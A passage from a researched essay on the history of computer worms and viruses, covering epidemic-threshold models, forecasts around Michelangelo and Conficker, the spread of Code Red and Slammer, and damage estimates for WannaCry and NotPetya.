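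Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give the model as a single equation. With *I* for the number of infected computers, *N* for all computers, *k* for the average number of contacts per computer, *β* for the infection rate per contact and *δ* for the cure rate, it reads:

change in *I* per day = *β* × *k* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*N*) − *δ* × *I*

1. One infected computer surrounded by clean ones causes *β* × *k* new infections a day, and *I* of them cause *I* times as many.
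2. Some contacts already have the virus and cannot catch it twice. The term (1 − *I*/*N*) is the share that is still clean.
3. Meanwhile, people clean *δ* × *I* computers a day.
4. At the start of an outbreak nearly every contact is clean, so the number of infected computers grows only if *β* × *k* is larger than *δ*. Put another way, *β*/*δ* must be larger than 1/*k*. This value, 1/*k*, is the epidemic threshold, and a virus below it dies out.
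5. A virus above the threshold grows until new infections and cures balance. That happens when *N* × (1 − *δ*/(*β* × *k*)) computers have it.

An imaginary company has 1,000 PCs, 20 of them infected. An infected PC passes the virus to any given contact about once in 100 days, so *β* is 0.01.

| Contacts per PC | Average time until someone removes the virus | New infections per day | Cures per day | Result |
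|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 days | 1.96 | 1.00 | Grows and levels off at 500 PCs |
| 4 | 20 days | 0.78 | 1.00 | Dies out |
| 10 | 8 days | 1.96 | 2.50 | Dies out |

The virus is the same in every row. With a cure time of 20 days, its ratio of infection rate to cure rate is 0.2. That is above the threshold of 0.1 for people who swap disks with ten others, but not the threshold of 0.25 for people who swap with four. Sparse sharing therefore raises the threshold, and in the early 1990s most people exchanged disks with only a few others. Faster cleaning also limits spread, because it lowers the virus's ratio. This fits what IBM saw in the companies it monitored, where viruses kept arriving from outside but hardly spread.

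The model does not explain why real viruses often persisted for years at a very low level. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues' *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997) pointed out that, under the model, a virus should either disappear or infect a large share of all computers, like the 500 PCs in the first row, unless its ratio is very close to the threshold. Part of the explanation is that people shared disks in cliques. If Alice swaps with Bob and Bob with Carol, Alice probably swaps with Carol too, so a virus keeps reaching computers it has already infected. In simulations, this slowed early growth to something like what IBM had observed. Sparse sharing also lowered the final level of infection, but not enough to match the data. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) suggests that infections also stayed low in well-protected companies because staff who found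 one infected machine checked its neighbours.

A different fault makes the simple model too optimistic. It uses the average number of contacts, but in many networks a few computers have far more contacts than the rest, as Cohen had already found when he measured who shared programs with whom. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that, in their own more general model, the threshold is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network, a number calculated from the full table of who connects to whom. Suppose one file server connects to 100 PCs that have no other links. The average computer has about two contacts, so the simple formula gives a threshold of about 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 10, which gives a threshold of 0.1. The virus in the example above has a ratio of 0.2, so it can persist in this network under the more general model, although the simple formula predicts that it will die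 out.

Changes in ordinary computing also moved viruses across the threshold, usually unintentionally. Brain spread only when people started their computers from floppy disks, and it nearly vanished once PCs had hard disks. Viruses that infected program files declined after 1992 because Windows 3.1 often failed to start on an infected computer, so users had to get rid of the virus even if they never knew they had one. Viruses that infected the start-up area of a disk left Windows running and grew more common. White and colleagues had predicted both trends in 1994. They didn't credit antivirus software, though they made it and admitted they would have liked to, because older antivirus programs could detect all of the common viruses and only some of those viruses had declined.

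They also warned in 1995 that global networks could make the problem much worse, and two years later Kephart and colleagues wrote that viruses might spread "orders of magnitude faster" once people no longer had to pass them on. Later infection counts fit that forecast. According to the Stanford project, annual surveys by ICSA Labs, a security testing company, found 10 infections per 1,000 PCs per month in early 1996 and 91 in early 2000, though these figures are not directly comparable with IBM's counts. The rise was sharpest between 1998 and 1999, when email worms such as Melissa became common. Halstead and Righetti write that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. People who had concluded from Michelangelo that viruses were mostly hype had drawn the wrong lesson, since viruses had spread little in earlier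 years because contact between computers was slow and sparse.

### Conficker's deadline, 1 April 2009

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread over networks to Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Within a few months it had infected several million machines. Every day each copy calculated a new list of internet addresses and checked some of them for instructions, so the operators could regain control of the infected machines by registering one address from the list.

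Researchers who took apart a new version of the Conficker worm in March 2009 found that on 1 April it would start generating 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. This was much better evidence than anyone had offered for the prediction that the Michelangelo virus could hit five million computers, because the date was in the code and other researchers could confirm it. But they could tell from the code only when the worm would look for new instructions, not what those instructions would be.

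Commercial interest was again an unreliable guide to who would make alarming predictions. Analysts at SRI, a research institute that did not sell antivirus software to the public, described a worst case in which the botnet became a weapon able to disrupt the internet itself, and thought large-scale fraud was the milder possibility. An executive from Symantec, which did sell antivirus software, appeared in a report on the worm on the television programme *60 Minutes* three days before the deadline. F-Secure, another antivirus company, told its readers that week not to expect anything dramatic.

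On 1 April the infected machines began checking the longer list, and nothing else happened. About a week later the operators sent out an update through direct links between infected machines instead. Some machines then received a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product that asked victims for about $50. The worm had already done more serious harm in January, when it disrupted computers at the French navy and at hospitals in Sheffield, England. Those incidents had no deadline and drew less attention.

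### "Electronic Pearl Harbor"

The most durable forecast had no date. In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, who sold security advice, told a House subcommittee that American computers were so badly protected that they amounted to "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". He was largely right about the weak defences, but he offered much less evidence about who would attack, or why. That year he published a novel in which a Japanese businessman takes revenge on the United States through its computers. According to Rosenberger's timeline, in January 1992 he wrongly told a news agency that Michelangelo could spread when someone merely read a data disk.

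Officials adopted the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor." In October 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, used it to warn that attackers could derail trains carrying dangerous chemicals, contaminate water supplies and shut down power across large parts of the country. He could cite a recent attack that had wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. He was also pressing Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled that summer.

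No attack of this kind has hit the United States in the 35 years since Schwartau's testimony. That is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a prediction without a date or a probability never clearly fails. The most similar events have been much smaller. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

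In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, made the most detailed case against predictions of cyber disaster. Lawson objected that they lump very different threats together and rely on hypothetical stories. The Technology Liberation Front's *Sean Lawson tempers cyber doom* (2011) outlines the alternative of estimating the effects of a cyber disaster from past disasters, including blackouts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Lawson concluded that people and infrastructure usually cope better than planners expect, and that panic and social collapse are rare. A 2013 article with the same main title, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, traces the scenarios to an older Western fear of technology out of control. Lawson's later book chapter, *From Wire Devils to Cyber Squirrels*, traces that fear back to nineteenth-century electric grids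 and communication networks.

Lawson's evidence is good against predictions of social collapse but weaker against predictions of great harm. Katrina killed more than a thousand people, so a society can hold together and still suffer terribly. Hurricanes also differ from worms in how widely they strike and what they destroy. A hurricane hits one region and the others send help, whereas a worm can hit every region that uses the same software on the same day, although it leaves roads and buildings standing.

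The political scientist Thomas Rid disputed the military half of the metaphor in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that became a book the next year. He took three conditions for an act of war from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz: it must be violent or potentially violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political aim. Rid found no cyberattack on record that met all three, and classed politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that force can be an act of war without killing anyone, in which case some sabotage would qualify.

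Their dispute is mainly about what to call an attack. The label matters for deciding which agency should respond and what the law allows, but it doesn't limit how much damage an attack can do. The NotPetya worm of 2017, for example, could fail Rid's test for war and still be one of the costliest cyberattacks ever.

### Did the warnings prevent the disasters?

On 6 March 1992, a reporter asked McAfee whether he had overstated the danger of the Michelangelo virus. He said that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. Joe Pujals, who managed computer information for the state of California, likewise thought there would have been serious problems without the hype. A warning can make a forecast look wrong by persuading people to remove the danger. But anyone can defend a failed forecast this way, so the claim needs evidence. If precautions had removed the virus from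 millions of computers, the people who took them should have found it in roughly the predicted numbers.

Many people checked their PCs for Michelangelo before its trigger date. Shops sold out of antivirus software, and Symantec counted more than 250,000 users who obtained its free Michelangelo remover. In the two weeks before the date, White and colleagues saw virus reports from the PCs they monitored rise to a record. But that record was below one incident per 1,000 PCs, counting all viruses, and people found the harmless Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo.

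The lowest American forecast in the table was Case's, at 500,000 computers. Brunnstein's figures imply that the US had roughly 60 million PCs, so Case's forecast meant that about eight in every thousand were infected. At that rate, about 2,000 of AT&T's 250,000 PCs would have had the virus. Only two lost data, so if precautions were the reason, AT&T's staff must have found and cleaned nearly all the others. Yet IBM was finding the virus far less often than Case's rate on the PCs it monitored, which were searched heavily. The monitored offices were better protected than most, which explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. IBM's researchers estimated at the time that Michelangelo would destroy data on about as many computers as would have an ordinary disk failure that day.

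The warnings still did some good. Anyone who removed Michelangelo on 5 March saved files they would have lost the next morning. Incident reports also fell for a few months because people had removed so many other viruses. Charles Rutstein of the National Computer Security Association argued that the hype was justified if it saved one critical machine at a hospital. But White and colleagues thought that people had spent "vast sums of money and time" on a small threat. Some of the effort was also poorly directed, since Symantec's free program looked only for Michelangelo. A newspaper columnist and a television science editor told people to leave their computers running from 5 to 7 March, which would have failed if the power went out.

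The argument is stronger for Conficker, because defenders acted before the deadline and against the mechanism the forecast was about. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's operators could use them. For the new version, this meant tracking 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national registries. In a 2011 review, the group said its greatest success was keeping the operators from controlling the botnet, and its greatest failure was not cleaning the infected computers.

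Even so, the blocking cannot be the whole reason nothing terrible happened. The April update reached machines through the direct link, which the group had not closed, and millions of computers remained infected. So for a while the operators could have sent at least some of those machines a disk-wiping program. They sent spam software and fake antivirus instead, probably because they wanted money and a wrecked computer would have earned them nothing.

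## How fast can a worm spread?

IBM's researchers correctly predicted in the 1990s that viruses would spread far faster once people no longer had to pass them on. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 computers in a day, and in January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm reached most of its targets in about ten minutes. The sudden spread in cinematic scenarios is therefore realistic, but these worms are not evidence for the total destruction, since neither destroyed data and each could infect only machines running particular Microsoft software.

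### Code Red

The security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July. Each infected server was supposed to attack random internet addresses, but a programming mistake made every copy work through the same lists. Most attempts went to machines that were immune or already infected, so the worm spread slowly. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version without the mistake began to spread.

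In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked this version by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact such addresses, so a machine that kept trying to was probably infected. The researchers saw more than 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours, and at its peak the worm was infecting over 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to start flooding the White House website with traffic on the 20th of each month. According to SpaceDaily, the site's webmaster foiled the attack by changing the site's numeric address.

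Code Red replaced some websites' front pages with the words "Hacked by Chinese", though no evidence connects it to Chinese hackers. Its unusual web request also crashed routers, modems and printers that it could not infect. Restarting an infected server removed the worm, but on 19 July there were so many infection attempts that some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

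Many of the victims did not know they were running a web server. In August, the number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning local time and fell in the evening, a pattern consistent with office PCs that people switched off at night. Moore and colleagues also found that counting IP addresses could greatly exaggerate an outbreak. Over two weeks in August, they saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but no more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly gave computers new addresses, so the larger number included the same machines many times.

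### The growth equation

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with one equation:

da/dt = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

- *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1.
- *t* is time, here in hours, and da/dt is the speed at which *a* is rising.
- *K* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start of the outbreak.
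- (1 − *a*) is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean.

This is the previous section's model of disk-borne viruses without the cure term, and with *K* replacing the infection rate times the number of contacts. Leaving out cures is reasonable when an outbreak takes hours and patching takes days. It also removes the epidemic threshold, so in this model any worm with a *K* above zero eventually infects every vulnerable machine, and *K* only determines how long that takes.

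Early in an outbreak (1 − *a*) is nearly 1, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is 0.69/*K*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Staniford and colleagues found that a *K* of about 1.8 per hour fitted Code Red. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and one infected at the start, the equation gives the following:

1. The number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/1.8 hours, or about 23 minutes.
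2. The worm reaches half of the vulnerable machines after 7.1 hours and 90 percent after 8.3 hours.
3. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, at about 2,700 new infections a minute.

The real outbreak was close to this. The two teams' fitted curves put the halfway point between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, six to seven hours after the corrected version appeared. The measured peak of just over 2,000 infections a minute is somewhat lower than the equation's, but Moore and colleagues lost their best data at about that time, when a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic.

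The equation fits less well late in the day, when the worm spread more slowly than predicted. Zou, Gong and Towsley's *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* attributes the slowdown to countermeasures by internet providers and users and to congestion caused by the worm, neither of which the equation includes.

On 1 August Code Red began spreading again, as programmed, and infected about 275,000 machines that day. This time *K* was only about 0.7, so the number of infections doubled about every hour. Since *K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of them in the meantime. That estimate is probably too high. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the original victims every day and found that only 32 percent had the patch before 1 August, despite national news coverage. The share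 rose to 64 percent only after the worm came back. Blocking by internet providers may explain some of the gap between the estimate and the 32 percent.

### The Warhol worm

Nicholas Weaver, then a graduate student at Berkeley, forecast that a better-designed worm could spread much faster, attacking every vulnerable machine in the world in about 15 minutes, Science News reported in 2001. He called it a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone's fifteen minutes of fame.

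Weaver argued that Code Red wasted most of its time, a point he developed with Staniford and Paxson in their 2002 paper. With the values above, it needs about five of its first eight hours to infect 10,000 machines, less than 3 percent of the total. An attacker who had found likely targets in advance could skip most of that slow start. Because Code Red guessed addresses at random, different copies also kept trying the same ones, which they could avoid by dividing the addresses among themselves. An infected machine could also make many more attempts per second than Code Red did. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines, more attempts per second alone cut the time to under an hour, and all the changes together cut it to roughly 15 minutes.

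Some security specialists doubted the 15-minute estimate. In *What, Me Worry About Warhol Worms?* (2001), Dyson listed practical obstacles, such as addresses that never reply, slow computers, and the programming mistakes that every worm so far had contained. He also expected a very fast worm to congest the networks it depended on. He thought these problems together would make the spread take at least ten times as long. In *Flash Worms and congestion* (2001), Staniford defended an even faster hypothetical design, the "flash worm", against similar criticism, arguing that congestion would probably not stop it but conceding that nobody could know for certain until someone built one.

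### SQL Slammer

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, about five months after the 2002 paper. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute.

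Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* why Slammer spread so much faster than Code Red. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, which often never came, so an infected machine could try only about 11 addresses a second. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the length of two or three sentences, and fitted into a single message that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second, and the fastest one the researchers observed sent 26,000.

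A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means a *K* of about 4.9 per minute. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and one infected at the start, the equation predicts that the worm will infect half of them in 2.3 minutes and 90 percent in 2.7 minutes. The worm followed this curve at first, but after about three minutes its attempts levelled off at about 55 million a second because it had filled many of the network's links. The researchers inferred from the rate of attempts that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, since their monitors could not show exactly when each machine was infected.

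| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between patch and outbreak | 23 days | About 6 months |
| Machines infected | About 360,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Attempts per second by each infected machine | About 11 | About 4,000 at first |
| Early doubling time | About 23 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Time to reach 90 percent, from the equation | 8.3 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| Observed | Close to saturation within 14 hours | Over 90 percent within 10 minutes |

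The published doubling times are slightly inconsistent. The first Slammer report also gives a rate of 7 new infections per machine per minute, which implies doubling every 6 seconds. It puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, although the fitted curves imply 23 to 26. In both cases the researchers seem to have reported 1/*K*, the time an outbreak takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, instead of the doubling time. Depending on the figures used, Slammer spread roughly 160 to 260 times as fast as Code Red.

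Slammer had no destructive payload, and all the damage was a side effect of its traffic. Infected machines sent so much that whole sites lost their internet connections and some routers and switches crashed. Data-entry terminals failed at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, part of Bank of America's cash machine network went down, and airlines cancelled flights. Weaver told SpaceDaily that Slammer's writers could have erased the hard drives of infected machines with "a slightly larger version". He and Paxson estimated in 2004 what a worst-case worm might cost.

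Bradner (2003) wrote in *Doing better than Andy* that Slammer had "more than vindicated" the Warhol forecast. That is true of the forecast's speed but less true of its reasoning. Slammer had no advance list of targets and did not divide the scanning among its copies. It picked addresses at random, as Code Red had, and made up for this by sending far more messages than the forecasters had assumed. Their fastest simulated worm made only 100 attempts a second. Slammer also had fewer machines to infect than the simulated worm. Dyson had correctly predicted that such a worm would contain mistakes and congest the networks it used, but these problems slowed Slammer much less than he expected.

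### What limits growth

For a worm that guesses addresses at random, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, give a simple formula for the growth rate:

*K* = *r* × *N* / 2³²

Here *r* is the number of attempts each infected machine makes per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible internet addresses under the numbering system of the time. An attempt succeeds only if it reaches a vulnerable machine, and the chance of that is *N*/2³². For Slammer, 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 machines give a *K* of 0.07 per second and a doubling time of 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. Having more than 75,000 vulnerable machines would explain the small gap, and the researchers considered their count a minimum.

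The formula is less accurate for Code Red. It gives a *K* of 3.3 per hour, nearly twice the measured value, perhaps because it assumes that every infection attempt reaches its target and that every vulnerable machine is switched on.

When fewer machines are vulnerable, a worm's guesses miss more often and it spreads more slowly. Before Slammer, researchers therefore thought that software on fewer than about 20,000 internet-connected machines was a poor target for worms. But at Slammer's rate of attempts, the formula and the growth equation together imply that a worm could infect 90 percent of 20,000 machines in about 11 minutes, so using rare software offers little protection against a fast worm.

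Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry, was the main limit on Slammer's speed. At its peak, the worm made 55 million infection attempts a second from at least 75,000 machines. That is at most about 730 per machine, less than a fifth of the early average. Later infections added little because they shared full links with earlier ones. A larger worm fills links sooner, and one that carried its own AI model would be gigabytes in size, compared with Slammer's 376 bytes.

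Two mistakes in Slammer's random number generator also limited its scanning, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different values, and together they covered nearly all of it. The mistakes hindered researchers more than the worm, because a monitor in any one place never received traffic from some of the infected machines.

A worm can spread much faster if it doesn't have to guess where its targets are. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated a worm with a list of all its targets prepared in advance and found that it could infect 95 percent of a million machines in about half a second. Nobody had reported such a worm in the wild, and the simulation assumed that the list was accurate. Real lists go out of date as people move, patch and disconnect computers.

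Firewalls, which block unwanted connections to an organisation's network, also hold back worms that have only one way to spread. The Nimda worm of September 2001 got past many firewalls because it had at least five ways to spread, including email, which most firewalls let through. At one laboratory in Berkeley, Nimda's attempts to connect rose in half an hour from almost none to nearly 100 a second.

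### Why people could not respond in time

Within an hour, administrators at many sites were blocking Slammer's messages, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the blocking began. If Slammer had used the channel that carries ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

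*Internet Quarantine* estimates how fast a response to a worm would need to be. In its simulations, every clean computer on the internet learns of an infection after a set delay and immediately starts blocking the worm. Blocking the addresses of infected machines stopped a worm like Code Red only if the delay was under 20 minutes. Recognising and blocking the worm's own code worked with a delay of up to two hours, because one description of the code covers every copy. For a worm that made 1,000 infection attempts a second, even this better method needed a delay of no more than about two minutes, and Slammer's early average was four times that rate.

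Those results assume everyone takes part. When only the 100 largest network operators filtered traffic, a worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect 18 percent of vulnerable machines within a day, however quickly the operators reacted. It spread along the few routes that did not pass through their networks. Automatic filters would therefore help against fast worms but could not replace preventive measures.

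For both Code Red and Slammer, the best such measure was a patch that was available before the outbreak. Some other measures work even against a zero-day. An office PC that does not run a web server cannot catch a web server worm. Staniford agreed with a critic that blocking servers from opening outgoing connections would be an excellent defence against flash worms, because an infected server could not pass the worm on. Limiting how many new machines a computer can contact per second could slow an outbreak up to tenfold if everyone did it, although growth would still be exponential. Moore and colleagues also recommended that critical networks cap the traffic from any one machine, so that a few infected computers cannot cut off the rest.

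Speed also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it makes a worm easier to notice. People noticed Slammer because it congested networks, and administrators had noticed the Morris worm because it slowed their computers. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, defenders might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. Staniford and colleagues had a similar worry about slow worms that hide in normal traffic. People would have time to respond to such a worm, but only if they knew that something was wrong.

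## How much damage did the worst worms do, and how much worse could they have been?

Code Red and Slammer spread quickly but did not damage their victims' data. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted or wiped files, and they may be the costliest cyberattacks on record. The best available estimates of the damage are $1–4 billion for WannaCry and about $10 billion for NotPetya. A worse version of either might have cost around $100 billion, but that figure depends heavily on how many more machines it would have infected and how much each infection would have cost.

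### The leaked exploit

Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit that took control of Windows computers through their file-sharing service. Halstead and Righetti cite press reports that NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the vulnerability and writing the code. The agency kept its tools secret for at least five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and several other NSA tools online. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many owners had not installed it.

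Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, call EternalBlue an elite exploit, meaning one that needs no action by the victim, gives high-level remote control and works on more than 10 million systems. By one estimate, about 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could infect if unpatched.

After the leak, attackers could use a year of expert work for free. WannaCry appeared within a month and NotPetya within three. Another worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive payload. Its author shut it down within weeks, after press coverage.

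### WannaCry, 12 May 2017

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, but very few victims paid. American prosecutors have charged three North Koreans with making it. If the aim was money, the worm was badly designed, because it could not match a payment to a particular computer.

The code contained another mistake. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address that nobody had registered, and it stopped if a page answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for a small fee about seven hours into the attack, and most new copies then shut themselves down. A few kept encrypting files because firewalls stopped them from reaching the address. Nobody knows why the worm's creators included this kill switch. Hutchins has suggested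 that they released the worm by accident before it was ready.

WannaCry's best-documented victim is the NHS, England's public health service. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found disruption in at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked staff out of devices at only 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without a recorded infection, for example because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and switched to pen and paper. The worm also locked 595 family doctors' practices out of their devices.

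NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled hospital appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500, based on the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 kept treating emergency patients all weekend, and five sent some patients elsewhere. Two hospitals were still sending patients elsewhere on 16 May, and the disruption lasted about a week. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

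These organisations could have protected themselves fairly easily. All the infected ones ran unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, mostly Windows 7, for which a patch existed. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had sent warnings in March and April. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out of even unpatched computers.

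### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine by Russian military intelligence. The hackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and sent the worm to its customers through the software. Inside a network, the worm spread to unpatched computers using EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also used Mimikatz, a freely available tool, to read passwords from an infected computer's memory. Those passwords let it spread to patched computers too, so one unpatched computer could put fully patched ones on the same network at risk.

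NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, since nobody could decrypt the files. It did more damage to each machine than WannaCry because it made the whole disk unusable, including the operating system. It infected about 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 percent of those at the post office. Halstead and Righetti put the worldwide total at about 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine, though this relies on one anonymous expert's count.

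NotPetya stopped spreading because it ran out of machines it could reach, not because anyone switched it off. It could spread only within a network, but the networks of multinational companies crossed borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian business, and from there the worm came close to wiping all the company's data. It also hit the American drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and many firms in Russia.

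Maersk recovered partly by luck. The worm wiped every copy of the directory that controlled who could use which machine on the company's network, except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, while handling about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. Merck had to interrupt production and borrowed doses of one of its own vaccines from a U.S. government stockpile.

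Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, did much more targeted damage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread to computers in many countries but did no harm to almost all of them, because its payload activated only when it found the Siemens control systems used at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges and probably wrecked about a thousand of them. A skilled attacker with a reason for restraint can therefore limit a worm's damage even if it spreads widely.

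### Why the damage figures are poor

Estimating a worm's cost requires adding up losses from thousands of victims in many countries, most of whom never publish their figures. Some of those losses are also offset by other companies' gains. If a Maersk customer ships with a competitor instead, Maersk loses revenue, but the world economy loses much less.

Tom Johansmeyer of the University of Kent has assembled the main dataset of past losses. His *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 events since 1998. An event qualifies if it affected a significant number of victims and caused at least $800 million in losses, in 2025 dollars. The list covers more than worms and even includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which came from a faulty update to security software.

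The 93 estimates behind this list come from 20 public sources, many of them popular articles on the "worst viruses ever" that seem to copy one another. Where the estimates differ, Johansmeyer used his own judgment. For CIH, the disk-erasing virus of 1998, he had one source with a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and called this "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

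The largest entries are SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), two worms that spread when people opened email attachments. An earlier version of the dataset listed their damage as $65 billion and $67 billion, and the latest lists about $73 billion for each. Together they make up about two-fifths of all listed losses. Halstead and Righetti reject both figures as unreliable. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates of SoBig's damage ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

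Many of the very large early damage estimates came from mi2g, a security company that kept its method secret and had a commercial interest in attracting attention. Its published figures also varied. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a June 2004 message to a network operators' mailing list, quotes mi2g's estimate for MyDoom as $22.6 billion, while Johansmeyer cites $38.5 billion from the same company.

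Halstead and Righetti also checked mi2g's figures against a survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. The mi2g data imply that annual damage from major attacks grew by a factor of 46 between 1999 and 2003, but losses in the survey grew by a factor of 1.6. Applying the survey's growth rate to the 1999 figure cuts the estimate for 2003 from $120 billion to $4 billion. The survey was incomplete too, but it is probably a better guide to the trend. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

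Johansmeyer defends mi2g partly on the ground that other experts attacked it, which is weak evidence of accuracy. His better defence is that his main conclusion, that economies can absorb losses of this size, holds even if the figures are inflated. In 2003, the worst year in the dataset, losses came to just over $130 billion, less than half of the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. He discloses in his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), that he does some work as a broker of cyber insurance and reinsurance, and that he studies how exaggerated fears keep investors out of that market. He therefore has an interest in showing that losses are manageable, but choosing high estimates works against it.

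Another of Johansmeyer's claims is more sensitive to inflated early figures. In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, he denies that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history. His latest dataset lists nine events that cost more, seven of them from before 2005. If those seven figures are ten times too high, only Storm Worm and Conficker would still rank above NotPetya. Neither wiped its victims' data, and the Storm Worm figure has a single source.

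People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes the American insurance definition, which requires $25 million in insured losses and a significant number of affected insurers and customers. WannaCry and NotPetya meet that definition. In an article for War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer discusses a much stricter test by the policy analyst James Lewis, who requires "mass effect, including casualties and destruction" and finds no cyber catastrophe in 25 years, even counting WannaCry and NotPetya.

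### Where $1 billion and $10 billion come from

The most frequently quoted figure for NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, came from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, who published no calculation. Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which reached a similar total by a method that others can check. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, and got $1.8 billion. They then compared the profits of those companies' customers with those of similar firms that had no link to a victim, and estimated that the customers had lost about $7.3 billion. Together, the losses came to $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars.

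Four-fifths of this total is therefore a statistical estimate of harm to firms that the worm never infected. It may be too high, because competitors gained some of the lost business and some sales were only delayed. The German company Beiersdorf moved €35 million of sales into the next quarter. But the study left out Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals, which pushes the estimate down.

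Halstead and Righetti tried a second method as a check. Ukraine's finance minister had said the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $1,100 per infected machine. They raised this amount for richer countries in proportion to income and arrived at only $2.6 billion worldwide. They are right to trust this estimate less, because the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations" in the news article that reported the minister's claim.

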